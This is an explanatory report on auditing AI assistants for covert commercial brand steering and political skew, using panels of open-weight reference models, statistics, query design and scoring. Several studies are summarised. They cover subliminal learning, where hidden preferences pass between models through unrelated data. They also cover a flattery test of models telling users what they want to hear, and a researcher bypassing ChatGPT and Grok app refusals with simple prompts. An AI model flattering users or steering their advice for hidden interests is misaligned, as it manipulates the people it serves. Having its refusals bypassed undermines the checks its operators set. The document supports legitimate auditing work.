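Comparing a model's preferences with market share is a rougher check. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini models strongly favoured US companies, with odds ratios close to or above seven, while DeepSeek's preference was weaker. The preference persisted in electric vehicles, where Asian manufacturers such as BYD lead the market, so the models' preferences evidently did not follow sales.

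Monaco and colleagues compared how often brands appeared in models' answers with how often people in Italy searched Google for the brands' names. Across 1,176 brands in four sectors, a brand with ten times as many searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. An auditor could fit a line to data like these and look for brands far above it. But the line describes what models tend to do, and a brand may be above it because it is good.

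Measures such as market share and expert ratings don't estimate $p_0$. If Brand A sells 20% of running shoes, it doesn't follow that an unsteered assistant would name it in 20% of answers, especially as one answer often names several brands. Expert ratings may also be skewed by commissions that review sites earn on what they recommend. These measures are most useful as a second check after a model comparison has found a difference.

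### Three senses of "independent"

A reference model can be independent in its ownership, its training data or its weights. Its ownership is independent if its maker has no stake in the answers, its training data if it did not learn from the assistant or from the same material, and its weights if they were not derived from the assistant's. A model can easily be independent in one way but not another. For example, a copy of the assistant on an unrelated party's server may have independent ownership, but its weights are not independent.

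**Ownership** is the easiest criterion to check, but it can still complicate the choice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Amazon's Ergo as the best US open-weight model in early December 2026. Amazon is a retailer with its own products, so Ergo would be an awkward reference for an audit of shopping advice. Publishing the weights prevents Amazon from changing them later, but it doesn't rule out a preference that was there from the start.

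Independent **training data** is harder to ensure, because developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (*distillation*). If somebody trains an open model on the answers of an assistant steered toward Brand A, the open model will probably learn to recommend Brand A too.

Preferences can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits Cloud and colleagues with first showing this in 2025, and describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats. They train a "student" model on the teacher's responses to unrelated queries, then ask the student about the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher loves owls and the training data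 consists only of number sequences. The student still names owls when asked about animals, and brings them up in answers to everyday questions.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, so choosing a reference from another family gives an auditor some protection, but not complete protection. Tang and Anand (2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*) found that a preference can pass between different models much more strongly in one direction than in the other. They also found that random number sequences transferred a good deal of the preference even when they matched only how often the teacher used each number. They add that a related form of distillation is becoming more common. Most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, and a preference for a shoe brand may transfer more or less easily.

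If the reference has inherited some of the assistant's steering, comparing the two will understate that steering. When the reference inherits a fraction $h$ of the steering $S$, the gap contains only $(1-h)S$. With 17 points of steering and $h$ at one third, about 11 points remain. Inheritance can therefore cause an auditor to miss steering, but it shouldn't lead to a false accusation.

Models with different weights may still be closely related, because developers constantly adapt one another's open models. Three adaptations of Llama in a reference panel are therefore closer to one independent reference than three. When Gao and colleagues measured the distance between 13 models' outputs, models of the same family generally clustered together, whatever their size. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a Llama model with vision and its text-only relative were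 both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

### Skews and shared errors

A model that is independent in all three senses will still have biases. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) put 1,909 English-language queries to Chinese and international models. The Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of answers, and the international models did so in 31.2%. An auditor who compared an American assistant with a Chinese reference could therefore find a gap of 65.6 percentage points on a Chinese brand without any steering. Part of this gap arises because the Chinese models named more brands of every origin, but the gap for Western brands was only 9.2 points.

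Monaco and colleagues cite an audit in which open-weight models from the US, Europe and China all favoured home brands when ranking products. Stating the user's location could correct the rankings, so it makes sense to include the user's country in every question.

Some skews appear in open and closed models alike. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that GPT-4o and three open-weight models all tended to link local brands with negative attributes. Comparing an assistant with a reference model cancels such a skew only if it is equally strong in both, and here the strength varied. When the phrases "global brand" and "local brand" replaced the brand names, the association measured 0.39 and 0.57 in GPT-4o's two tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.05 and 0.07 in Google's open Gemma 7B.

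A *reference panel* of several models from different makers helps with individual quirks, since one model's tendency to recommend Brand A may offset another's tendency to omit it. It helps less with errors that the models share. In one of the datasets that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analysed, every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance when both missed a question. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a panel of the most accurate models may be less effective at offsetting them.

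Models from rival companies share errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were sometimes confidently wrong in the same way on hard science questions, but it tested only 46 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models' biases are, because the study calculated errors by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast. Two models that always answered "about 50%" would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Still, the likely causes that the paper suggests, such as training on much the same public web, also apply to recommendations for products such as shoes.

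Errors shared by the reference panel harm an audit only if the unsteered assistant wouldn't make them too. If every model, including the assistant, overrates famous brands, the tendency cancels out in the comparison. But four references with equally old training data would all overlook a shoe released this spring. They would agree closely with one another, and a more up-to-date assistant would look like an outlier.

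### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are now only months behind closed models. Raschka measures the lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the true gap is almost twice as large as they show.

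Fully open models trail much further behind, and there are few of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. The two best-known fully open models are Olmo and Apertus.

Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the current main family came out in November 2025 and its 3.1 update in December. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post on the launch, says anyone can download the models' full training data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as calling Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct its "most capable fully open chat model to date". It still seems the obvious choice from the family a year later, as Ai2 announced no new full-size Olmo between August and November 2026.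 Ai2's newest release, described in its *Introducing Olmicro* of 30 November, is a set of five small base models. These only continue text, so an auditor would have to train one further before asking it about products such as shoes.

Apertus is the Swiss counterpart. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), ETH Zurich and EPFL released version 1.5 on 24 July, adding image and audio input and better reasoning (CSCS, 2026). *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports an estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best US models at its 2025 launch. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, and version 2.0 is due in 2027. A Swiss agency that tested 1.5 still found it weaker than commercial models at limiting its answers to what its sources support, which matters if the reference has to read web pages.

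In an audit of product advice, the age of the reference model's knowledge can matter more than its benchmark score. Olmo 3.1 came out in December 2025, so without web search it can't recommend a shoe released in 2026. If Brand A launched that year, the reference model will never recommend it, and the assistant's entire recommendation rate for Brand A will appear as a gap, whether or not anyone paid for the recommendations.

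Letting the reference search the web may not fully make up for its ignorance of newer brands. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank fell from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. They see the invented name as a rough substitute for a brand founded after training. If they are right, a reference will undervalue a brand newer than its training data even when it reads the product page. Turning on search also didn't change the overall advantage of popular brands in the three commercial systems they tested. The safest course is to limit the main test to products on sale before the oldest reference's training cutoff, and to analyse newer ones separately.

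The reference's general ability also matters, but less directly. A weaker reference may fail to account for the user's wide feet and small budget, and default to famous brands. In the same study, describing the buyer reduced the models' preference for popular brands, so a reference that made less use of the description could make the assistant look biased against those brands.

### An example with four references

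In a hypothetical example, the assistant recommends Brand A in 40% of its answers, and four independent reference models do so in 22%, 25%, 28% and 31%. The assistant's rate is higher than that of every reference and 13.5 percentage points above their mean of 26.5%. Whether that gap is unusual depends on how much unsteered models differ from one another.

The references lie 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5 points from their mean. The squares of those distances add up to 45, and dividing by three (one less than the number of references) gives 15. The square root of 15 is the standard deviation, $s = 3.9$. A *prediction test* then asks whether the assistant could plausibly be a fifth draw from the same population of models:

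$$t = \frac{x - \bar{r}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{40 - 26.5}{3.87 \times \sqrt{1.25}} = 3.12$$

Here $x$ is the assistant's rate, $\bar{r}$ the panel's mean and $n$ the number of references. With four references the test has $n - 1 = 3$ *degrees of freedom*, which measure how much information the estimate of the spread is based on. $t$ therefore has to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and it falls just short. Based on the panel, we would expect a fifth unsteered model to score between about 12.7% and 40.3%, and the assistant is just inside that range.

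The 13.5-point gap is therefore inconclusive. It doesn't clear the assistant either, since steering of 13 points would look exactly like this.

The audit tests whether one ordinary model could score 40%. Dividing $s$ by $\sqrt{n}$ would instead test whether the average of all such models could be 40%. The resulting $t$ of 7 seems decisive but overstates the evidence, because individual models vary far more than averages do.

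The first few added references help most. If the spread stayed at 3.9 points, the smallest significant gap would be about 19 points with three references, 14 with four, 10 with eight and 8 with twenty. It would never fall below about 7.6, however many models the auditor added, so this test can't detect a tilt of 4 points unless the references agree more closely. A fifth reference that left the mean and spread unchanged would make the example significant. The auditor therefore has to fix the panel in advance, since someone who keeps adding models until the result is significant will usually succeed.

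The calculation also assumes that unsteered models' rates follow a bell curve and that the assistant, if unsteered, would resemble the panel models as closely as they resemble one another. Four rates can't confirm either assumption. Without the bell-curve assumption, the auditor knows only that the assistant's rate was the highest of five, which would happen to an unsteered model one time in five.

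### Why use an open reference if no model is neutral?

An audit may become an accusation, so the audited company will want to check it. An open-weight reference makes this possible because anyone can download the same file, ask the same questions and see whether they get the same rate. The company also can't alter the file after the auditor publishes the results. A closed commercial model may be closer to the assistant in ability, but its owner can change or withdraw it at any time, and then nobody can repeat the test.

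With a fully open model, an auditor can also investigate why the reference answers as it does. If Olmo favours Brand A, the auditor can search its training data for an obvious source of the preference. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open releases to discover unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Given how far fully open models trail, it is probably best to include one or two in a panel of stronger open-weight models rather than rely on them alone.

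One objection to using an open model as the reference is that no model is neutral. An open model learned from web text that includes a lot of marketing, its developers chose what to reward, and the skews described above are large. Using it to judge an assistant seems to replace one company's bias with another's.

A reference model supplies a point of comparison, so it does not have to be correct. The second control account served the same purpose in Hannák and colleagues' study of Google, where nobody assumed that a fresh account saw the "right" search results. The reference must not share the assistant's steering, and the auditor needs some idea of how far unsteered models normally differ from it.

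This reply is weakest when an auditor tries to measure steering from a single comparison, because any bias in the reference becomes an error in the estimate. It is much stronger when the auditor is measuring a change. Suppose a reference always names Brand A ten percentage points more often than an unsteered assistant would. It would be a poor guide to how often an assistant should name the brand. But if the assistant's rate rose from 30% to 40% in the month an advertising deal began, while the reference's rate on the same questions stayed the same, the reference's constant bias would not affect the ten-point rise.

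## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

Once the reference panel is fixed, the auditor can start asking questions. Many mistakes at this stage let the assistant and the reference answer under different conditions, which creates a gap between their answers even when there is no steering.

### Choosing the questions

Auditors who write their own questions may end up with tidier ones than people ask. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping advice from ChatGPT and Google, took its questions from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. A small language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask what to buy. The researchers used 593 to refine their criteria, then checked the other 2,839 by hand and confirmed 2,528. These questions are good evidence of how people word a request, but the people in the collections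 lean towards technology, so their questions are a poor guide to what the public shops for.

For the audit, the team kept only broad questions about physical products. They dropped any that named a product or brand, because when someone asks whether a particular pair of headphones is worth buying, almost every answer from every system will mention that pair. They also dropped questions that included a price, place or date, and those that narrowed the request in several ways. After a final check by two people, 117 questions remained, with a median length of eight words. The researchers sent them with the original spelling mistakes.

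Broad questions can miss narrow steering. An assistant could recommend shoes impartially in general but favour a partner's brand only when the user mentions wide feet. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* that describing a buyer's needs changes which brands the models retrieve. It's worth adding a second set of detailed questions, also without brand names, and reporting its results separately.

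Language and country need separate settings, because many people shop in a language other than their country's main one. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) used nine groups of questions about business software and asked each in English, Estonian and Finnish, once for a buyer in Estonia and once for a buyer in Finland. That makes 54 versions, but an auditor can't count them as 54 separate questions, because answers to translations of the same question tend to be similar.

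Some steering may appear only when the user is already choosing between two products, and those questions have to name brands. The auditor can keep them in a separate set and write each in two mirrored versions, "compare A with B" and "compare B with A". Let $a_1$ be the share of answers that favour A when the question names A first, and $a_2$ the share when it names A second. Then

$$\text{preference for A} = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}.$$

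Suppose the assistant favours A in 70% of answers when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, while the reference favours A in 60% either way. Averaged over the two orders, both favour A 60% of the time, so there is no gap. An auditor who asked only "compare A with B" would have reported a gap of 10 percentage points.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used mirrored questions to measure flattery. Each of 100 personal disputes appeared in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and a model that sided with the writer in both was telling people what they wanted to hear.

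The auditor also needs a list of competing brands before looking at any answers. Malthouse and colleagues point out that a list built from the models' own recommendations leaves out every brand the models don't recommend. They started from market data and added a few brands that came up in trial runs. In an audit, those trial runs should include the reference models as well as the assistant, or the list will be skewed towards brands the assistant recommends.

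### Sending them

The choice of account affects whether an audit tests the version of ChatGPT that shows ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, says that users on Plus, Pro and Business plans don't see ads, nor do users whom the company identifies as under 18. So an auditor who uses a Plus account to test OpenAI's promise about answers is testing a version without ads. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions, which are easier to keep free of personal history. But OpenAI initially showed ads only to logged-in adults, so a logged-out audit might also miss the version where the company has the strongest commercial motive. A new, free adult account with memory and chat history switched off seems better for testing the promise.

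To keep the location constant, the Dutch team sent all its traffic through home internet connections in the Netherlands and set the browser's region and time zone to match. A reference model on the auditor's own computer doesn't receive these location clues, which is another reason to state the country in every question. The device should stay the same too. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok ads, used cheap and expensive phones to represent poorer and richer users, because advertisers might treat the two groups differently.

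Each question then gets a new browser profile and a new chat, so that cookies and earlier questions can't influence the answer. Wang and colleagues waited until every session had a fresh chat open and the question ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. The timing matters because companies update their products without notice. An open reference model's downloaded weights don't change, but if the model searches the web, it should search at the same time as the assistant.

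The auditor then repeats the whole set of questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made three passes and shuffled the questions before each one, leaving about two hours between repeats of the same question. Without shuffling, a change in the service halfway through each pass would affect the same questions every time. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) treats each answer as a random draw and recommends putting the same questions to the same systems in every later wave, so that auditors can tell a real change from chance. The auditor also needs these later waves to compare the assistant's change over time with the reference model's.

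The auditor should save the page as the user saw it, along with the text of the reply. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads shown while ChatGPT is still working on its answer. A copy of the finished reply would not include them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved the displayed page, screenshots and the data passing between the browser and the company's servers, which included details of searches and product cards.

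The search data can help show where a preference for a brand comes from. Monaco and colleagues checked whether a brand already appeared in the first search query that a GPT model wrote, before it had read any web page. If the user never mentioned Brand A but the assistant immediately searches for it, the search results can't be the original source of the preference. The auditor should also save links in full, including any tracking codes, because a code could show that the operator earns a commission on the sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues removed these codes so that they could match pages.

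All this is slower than using an API. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, to reduce the load on the companies' servers and avoid triggering bot defences. At that pace, collecting a thousand answers takes about 20 hours. They also warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing, even for research.

### What 117 shopping questions revealed

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their 117 questions three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to the two companies' APIs, and to Google Search, which often puts an "AI Overview" above its results. That made 1,755 attempts and 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing ones were AI Overviews, which the team could recover in only 134 of 351 searches. Of the 836 responses from the three consumer products, 700 recommended at least one product or brand, and these differed a good deal in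 manner:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person ("my pick would be") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best, overall or in its category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Groups products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Average overlap of products between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |

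The last row uses the Jaccard index, this time for lists of products. ChatGPT's overlap of 0.178 means that if it recommended five shoes each time, two answers to the same question would typically share only one or two. Two answers from AI Overviews would share about three. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

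ChatGPT's recommendations differed between repeats of the same question about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. So comparing one answer from an assistant with one from a reference will probably show a large difference, but asking the assistant twice would probably show one too.

The 79% is striking, but it isn't evidence of commercial steering. A company might train its assistant to sound decisive because users like that. A decisive tone could still make steering more effective, since a paid recommendation that begins "my pick would be" sounds like a friend's advice.

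### The API and the consumer product

For the same question, ChatGPT's website and its API shared an average of only 12.0% of their source domains, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. Some of this difference is noise, because repeating a question on the same route also changed the sources. Repeats overlapped by 26.0% on the website and 37.9% through the API. Both figures are well above 12.0%, so the two routes seem to use different sources. Gemini showed the same pattern, with 14.8% overlap between the routes and 29.8% and 43.0% within them.

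The kinds of source differed too. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while its website cited more technology magazines. Someone who audited only the API might have complained that ChatGPT relies on manufacturers' marketing, which is less true of the website consumers use.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared sources between the website and the API, but not the products recommended, and they couldn't confirm that both ran the same model. Wang and colleagues compared answers to identical test questions from the websites and APIs of seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with web search off wherever possible. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some differences were much larger, in both directions. On the flattery test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through its API.

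The team also tried to reproduce the consumer product through the API by adding leaked system prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's but hardly changed the difference in scores. The average absolute difference was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but outsiders have nothing better to use.

These are differences in test scores, and nobody has yet measured how much brand recommendations normally differ between the two routes. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on Enterprise accounts and Claude on paid ones, so advertising is unlikely to explain the differences. The results are still a warning for anyone who uses the provider's own API as a reference, because a gap of five or six points on Brand A could easily be the ordinary difference between two routes to one model.

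An audit run only through the API therefore doesn't show what consumers see. It can be a cheap way to try out questions or find brands worth investigating, but the auditor needs answers from the consumer product before making any claims about it.

### Who sees ChatGPT's ads

Sock puppets can show who gets ads in the consumer product. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used the characteristics of real neighbourhoods to create 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, though Uberti-Bona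 Marin and colleagues cite a rate of 10–14% from the same study when the prompts asked for product recommendations.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 would reduce the odds to $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, of their original value. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but didn't have enough accounts to rule one out. They also couldn't tell whether the income effect came from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in what the accounts talked about.

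The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI promises. The study audits how ads are delivered, so it does not show whether advertising changed the answers themselves.

Without a reference for comparison, it is hard to detect steering from how often advertisers appear in the answers beside their ads. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, an analysis by a company that sells search-marketing software, found that in 96.37% of ad placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is somewhat reassuring, but an assistant can recommend a company without citing its website. The remaining 3.63% don't prove steering either, because an assistant might cite a large shoe shop in answers about shoes even if the shop didn't advertise there.

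### AI agents as sock puppets

Most of these studies end at the first answer, but ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of its product answers, and Gemini and AI Overviews did so even more often. A real shopper would reply, and the final recommendation might come several messages later. A simulated shopper that follows a script can't reply sensibly to a question its writer didn't foresee.

Morosini and colleagues used *AI agents*, language models that can carry out actions, on X. They gave each agent a personality built from census data and a survey of political types. The agent read each post, decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and then saw what X offered next.

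Where those researchers varied the account's visible profile, an auditor of assistants could keep the personality fixed and vary the system it talks to:

$$\text{gap}_\pi = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{assistant}, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{reference}, \pi]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's *policy*, the complete instructions that determine how it behaves. $Y$ is an outcome, such as "the final recommendation is Brand A", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many conversations. The same imaginary shopper, say a beginner with wide feet and little money, shops many times with each system.

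However, the two conversations soon diverge. If the assistant asks about budget and the reference asks about running surface, the shopper gives them different information, and the assistant and the reference may recommend different shoes for that reason alone. To limit this, the auditor can give the agent a card of facts about the shopper and have it state all of them in the first message. Alternatively, the auditor can let the agent reveal a fact only when asked, which is more realistic but makes the choice of questions part of what the auditor measures. The agent should never bring up a brand itself, and the auditor should check the transcripts for this, because a language model playing a shopper favours some brands over others.

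Agents are more lifelike than scripts, but Morosini and colleagues acknowledge a growing literature on the limits of simulating people with language models. An agent's purchases can still show that two systems steer the same simulated shopper to different shoes, though it would be a mistake to read them as a forecast of what consumers will buy.

### Scores for product placement

Suppose a user asks an assistant about running shoes. The assistant recommends Brand A's shoe at €160, calls it light and well cushioned, and links to a shop that sells it. It then describes Brand B's shoe, at €110, as comfortable but quick to wear out, and Brand C's, at €95, as narrow. In this example, independent reviews agree on one drawback for each shoe, and Brand A's is poor grip on wet roads.

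| Score | What the auditor records | Brand A in this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Whether the brand's name appears | Yes |
| First position | Whether it is the first product recommended | Yes |
| Explicit pick | Whether the assistant presents it as its choice | Yes |
| Praise | Number of favourable claims | 2, against 1 for B and 0 for C |
| Omitted drawbacks | Known drawbacks left out | 1 of 1, against 0 of 1 for B and for C |
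| Links | Links to the product or a shop selling it | 1, against 0 for B and for C |
| Price | Price divided by the median for suitable shoes | 160 / 110 = 1.45 |

**Mentions** are the easiest to count, but the matching rule needs care. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, a brand counts if its name or a listed alias appears anywhere, even in a negative remark or a web address. The match ignores capital letters, so it would count the ordinary word "on" as a mention of the Swiss running-shoe brand On. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) keeps a separate *recommendation rate*, which counts a brand only if the answer presents it as something the user could choose or buy. Longer answers also mention more brands, so it helps to count only the first three or five products.

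An auditor can summarise **position** with the *mean reciprocal rank*, which Malthouse and colleagues use. A brand scores 1 for coming first in an answer, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 for being absent, and the auditor averages its scores across answers. If Brand A is first, third, absent and second in four answers, its score is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 + \tfrac{1}{2})/4 = 0.46$. It's safer to report how often the brand comes first as well, because a brand that always comes second scores 0.5, and so does one that comes first half the time and is otherwise absent. Position also means less when an answer groups shoes by purpose, since the first group may just be the cheapest.

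For **explicit picks**, the auditor should compare each brand's share of the picks rather than its share of all answers, because models differ in how often they state a pick. If an assistant states a pick in 79% of answers and a reference does so in 7%, and Brand A gets 30% of the picks from each, then Brand A is the pick in 23.7% of the assistant's answers and 2.1% of the reference's. This gap of almost 22 points involves no favouritism, and every other popular brand would show one too. Brand A's share of the picks is 30% in both. The drawback of this comparison is a small sample, since a hundred answers from the reference contain only about seven picks.

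**Praise and omitted drawbacks** can be scored only by comparison with competing products, because some assistants are more enthusiastic or more thorough than others. Suppose the assistant leaves out 90% of Brand A's known drawbacks and 60% of its rivals', while the reference model leaves out 80% and 75%. The assistant favours Brand A by 30 percentage points and the reference model by 5, so the gap is 25. The list of drawbacks has to come from independent tests and be written before the audit begins. Otherwise the auditor may notice only omissions that fit their suspicion.

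**Links** include the product cards and "buy" buttons around the answer, which the auditor should score separately from links in the text. The auditor should take **prices** from shops on the day of the audit, because the assistant may quote old ones. The price score is more informative for the sponsored flights in the experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* revisits than for shoes, because more expensive shoes may be better.

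An auditor who calculates all seven scores has seven chances to find something by luck, and should therefore name the main one in advance.

### Checking the scorer

A short program can count names and links, but recognising praise or a missing drawback requires understanding the answer. With thousands of answers, this will usually be done by another language model. Before relying on one, the auditor has to check how often its judgements match people's.

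Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues first wrote a *codebook*, a set of rules for each label, and improved it by labelling some answers themselves and discussing where they disagreed. Three people then independently labelled 90 new answers and settled their differences without seeing the model's labels. Only afterwards did the team compare the model with the agreed human labels, using *Krippendorff's alpha*:

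$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain percentages can make agreement look much better than it is. When three people in this study judged whether messages really asked for shopping advice, all three agreed on 89.3% of them, but alpha was only 0.65. Most of the messages did ask for advice, so people who said "yes" nearly every time would have agreed often anyway.

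The model was good at listing the recommended products (0.882) and fairly good at spotting first-person preferences (0.776) and products called the best (0.698). It was weak at deciding whether an answer had one main recommendation with alternatives (0.439) and very poor at recognising an unranked list (0.079). The researchers sensibly left those two out of their results. Scoring praise and omitted drawbacks probably requires at least as much interpretation, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model can do it just because it can list products.

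High agreement overall isn't enough for a comparison between two systems. Let $p$ be the true share of answers that praise Brand A, $s$ the share of those that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of the other answers that it wrongly counts as praise. Then

$$\text{measured share} = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both systems, the scorer only shrinks the gap, multiplying it by $s - f$. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, a true gap of 17 points is measured as 13.6. If the rates differ, the scorer can create a gap where none exists. For example, it might catch 95% of the assistant's praise but only 80% of the reference's, perhaps because the reference words it more drily. If both systems praise Brand A in half their answers and there are no false alarms, the measured shares are 47.5% and 40%, a gap of 7.5 points.

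To catch this, the auditor should compare the scorer with human labels separately for each system. That takes more labels than most studies collect. Most of the alphas above were computed from 56 answers across three products, or fewer than 20 per product on average, which is far too few to detect a difference between 95% and 80%.

An auditor looking for praise also needs to check a random sample of answers, including some in which the scorer found no praise. Wang and colleagues reported 98.7% agreement between their scorer and people over 1,280 items, but for most of their tests they reviewed only items that the scorer had marked wrong or couldn't read. This helps to find correct answers that the scorer had rejected, but it is a poor way to find wrong answers that it had accepted.

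Scorers, human or not, shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. People who expect the assistant to be biased may read a sentence as salesmanship in the assistant's answer but as helpful detail in the reference model's. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023), an early study of ads blended into generated text, had this problem in a mild form. Its three judges knew they were looking for ads and found them easy to spot, so the researchers also drew on people who hadn't been told to look for any.

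The auditor can help hide which system wrote each answer by mixing the answers in random order and removing logos, links and formatting, as Wang and colleagues did when they reduced everything to plain text. But style can still reveal the source. For example, scorers familiar with ChatGPT can recognise its use of "my pick". The auditor can ask the scorers to guess which system wrote each answer, and treat their scores more cautiously if they guess much better than chance.

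A model scorer may itself be biased towards one shoe brand, so the auditor can replace the names with "Product 1" and "Product 2" before asking it to count praise. The scorer may also come from the company under audit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues scored ChatGPT's answers with an OpenAI model, possibly the same one that wrote them. This probably did little harm when the task was to spot phrases such as "my pick", but a downloaded open-weight model from another maker is a better choice for judging favouritism.

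## Measuring viewpoint skew

Viewpoint skew is harder to measure than product placement, which an auditor can look for by counting how often a brand appears. There is no such simple count for answers to a question like "Should the government regulate AI companies more strictly?", and people who disagree about the answer often disagree about what a fair answer would contain. Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), "There is no agreed-upon definition of political bias."

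The reference model also has a slant, sometimes a large one. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races in the US midterm elections. It asked three times per race and told the models to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 97.4% of the answers that chose a major-party candidate, and Grok picked the Republican in 91.7%. An auditor who used either model as the reference for the other would therefore find a very large skew, Democratic if testing GPT and Republican if testing Grok.

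Those percentages leave out refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's. Web search also made a large difference. When Convovo turned it off and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races, and GPT in 43. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, so some of Grok's slant may have come from the pages it read. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question, but Tapan Parikh, who led the study, later got around the refusals with simple prompts. Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026) reports that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones.

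Open-weight reference models can also bias the measurement. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. A panel of open models could therefore make an ordinary closed assistant look as if someone had steered it to the left.

Studies of "political bias" measure at least three different things:

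- **Distance from a midpoint:** how far the answers are from some idea of the political centre.
- **Unequal treatment:** whether the assistant helps one side more than the other when the two make mirrored requests.
- **Change:** whether the assistant answers differently from how it did last month, or from another version of itself.

An assistant can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might argue either side equally well on request but always favour the left when asked to choose. A test for change won't detect this skew if the assistant has always had it.

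### Distance from a midpoint

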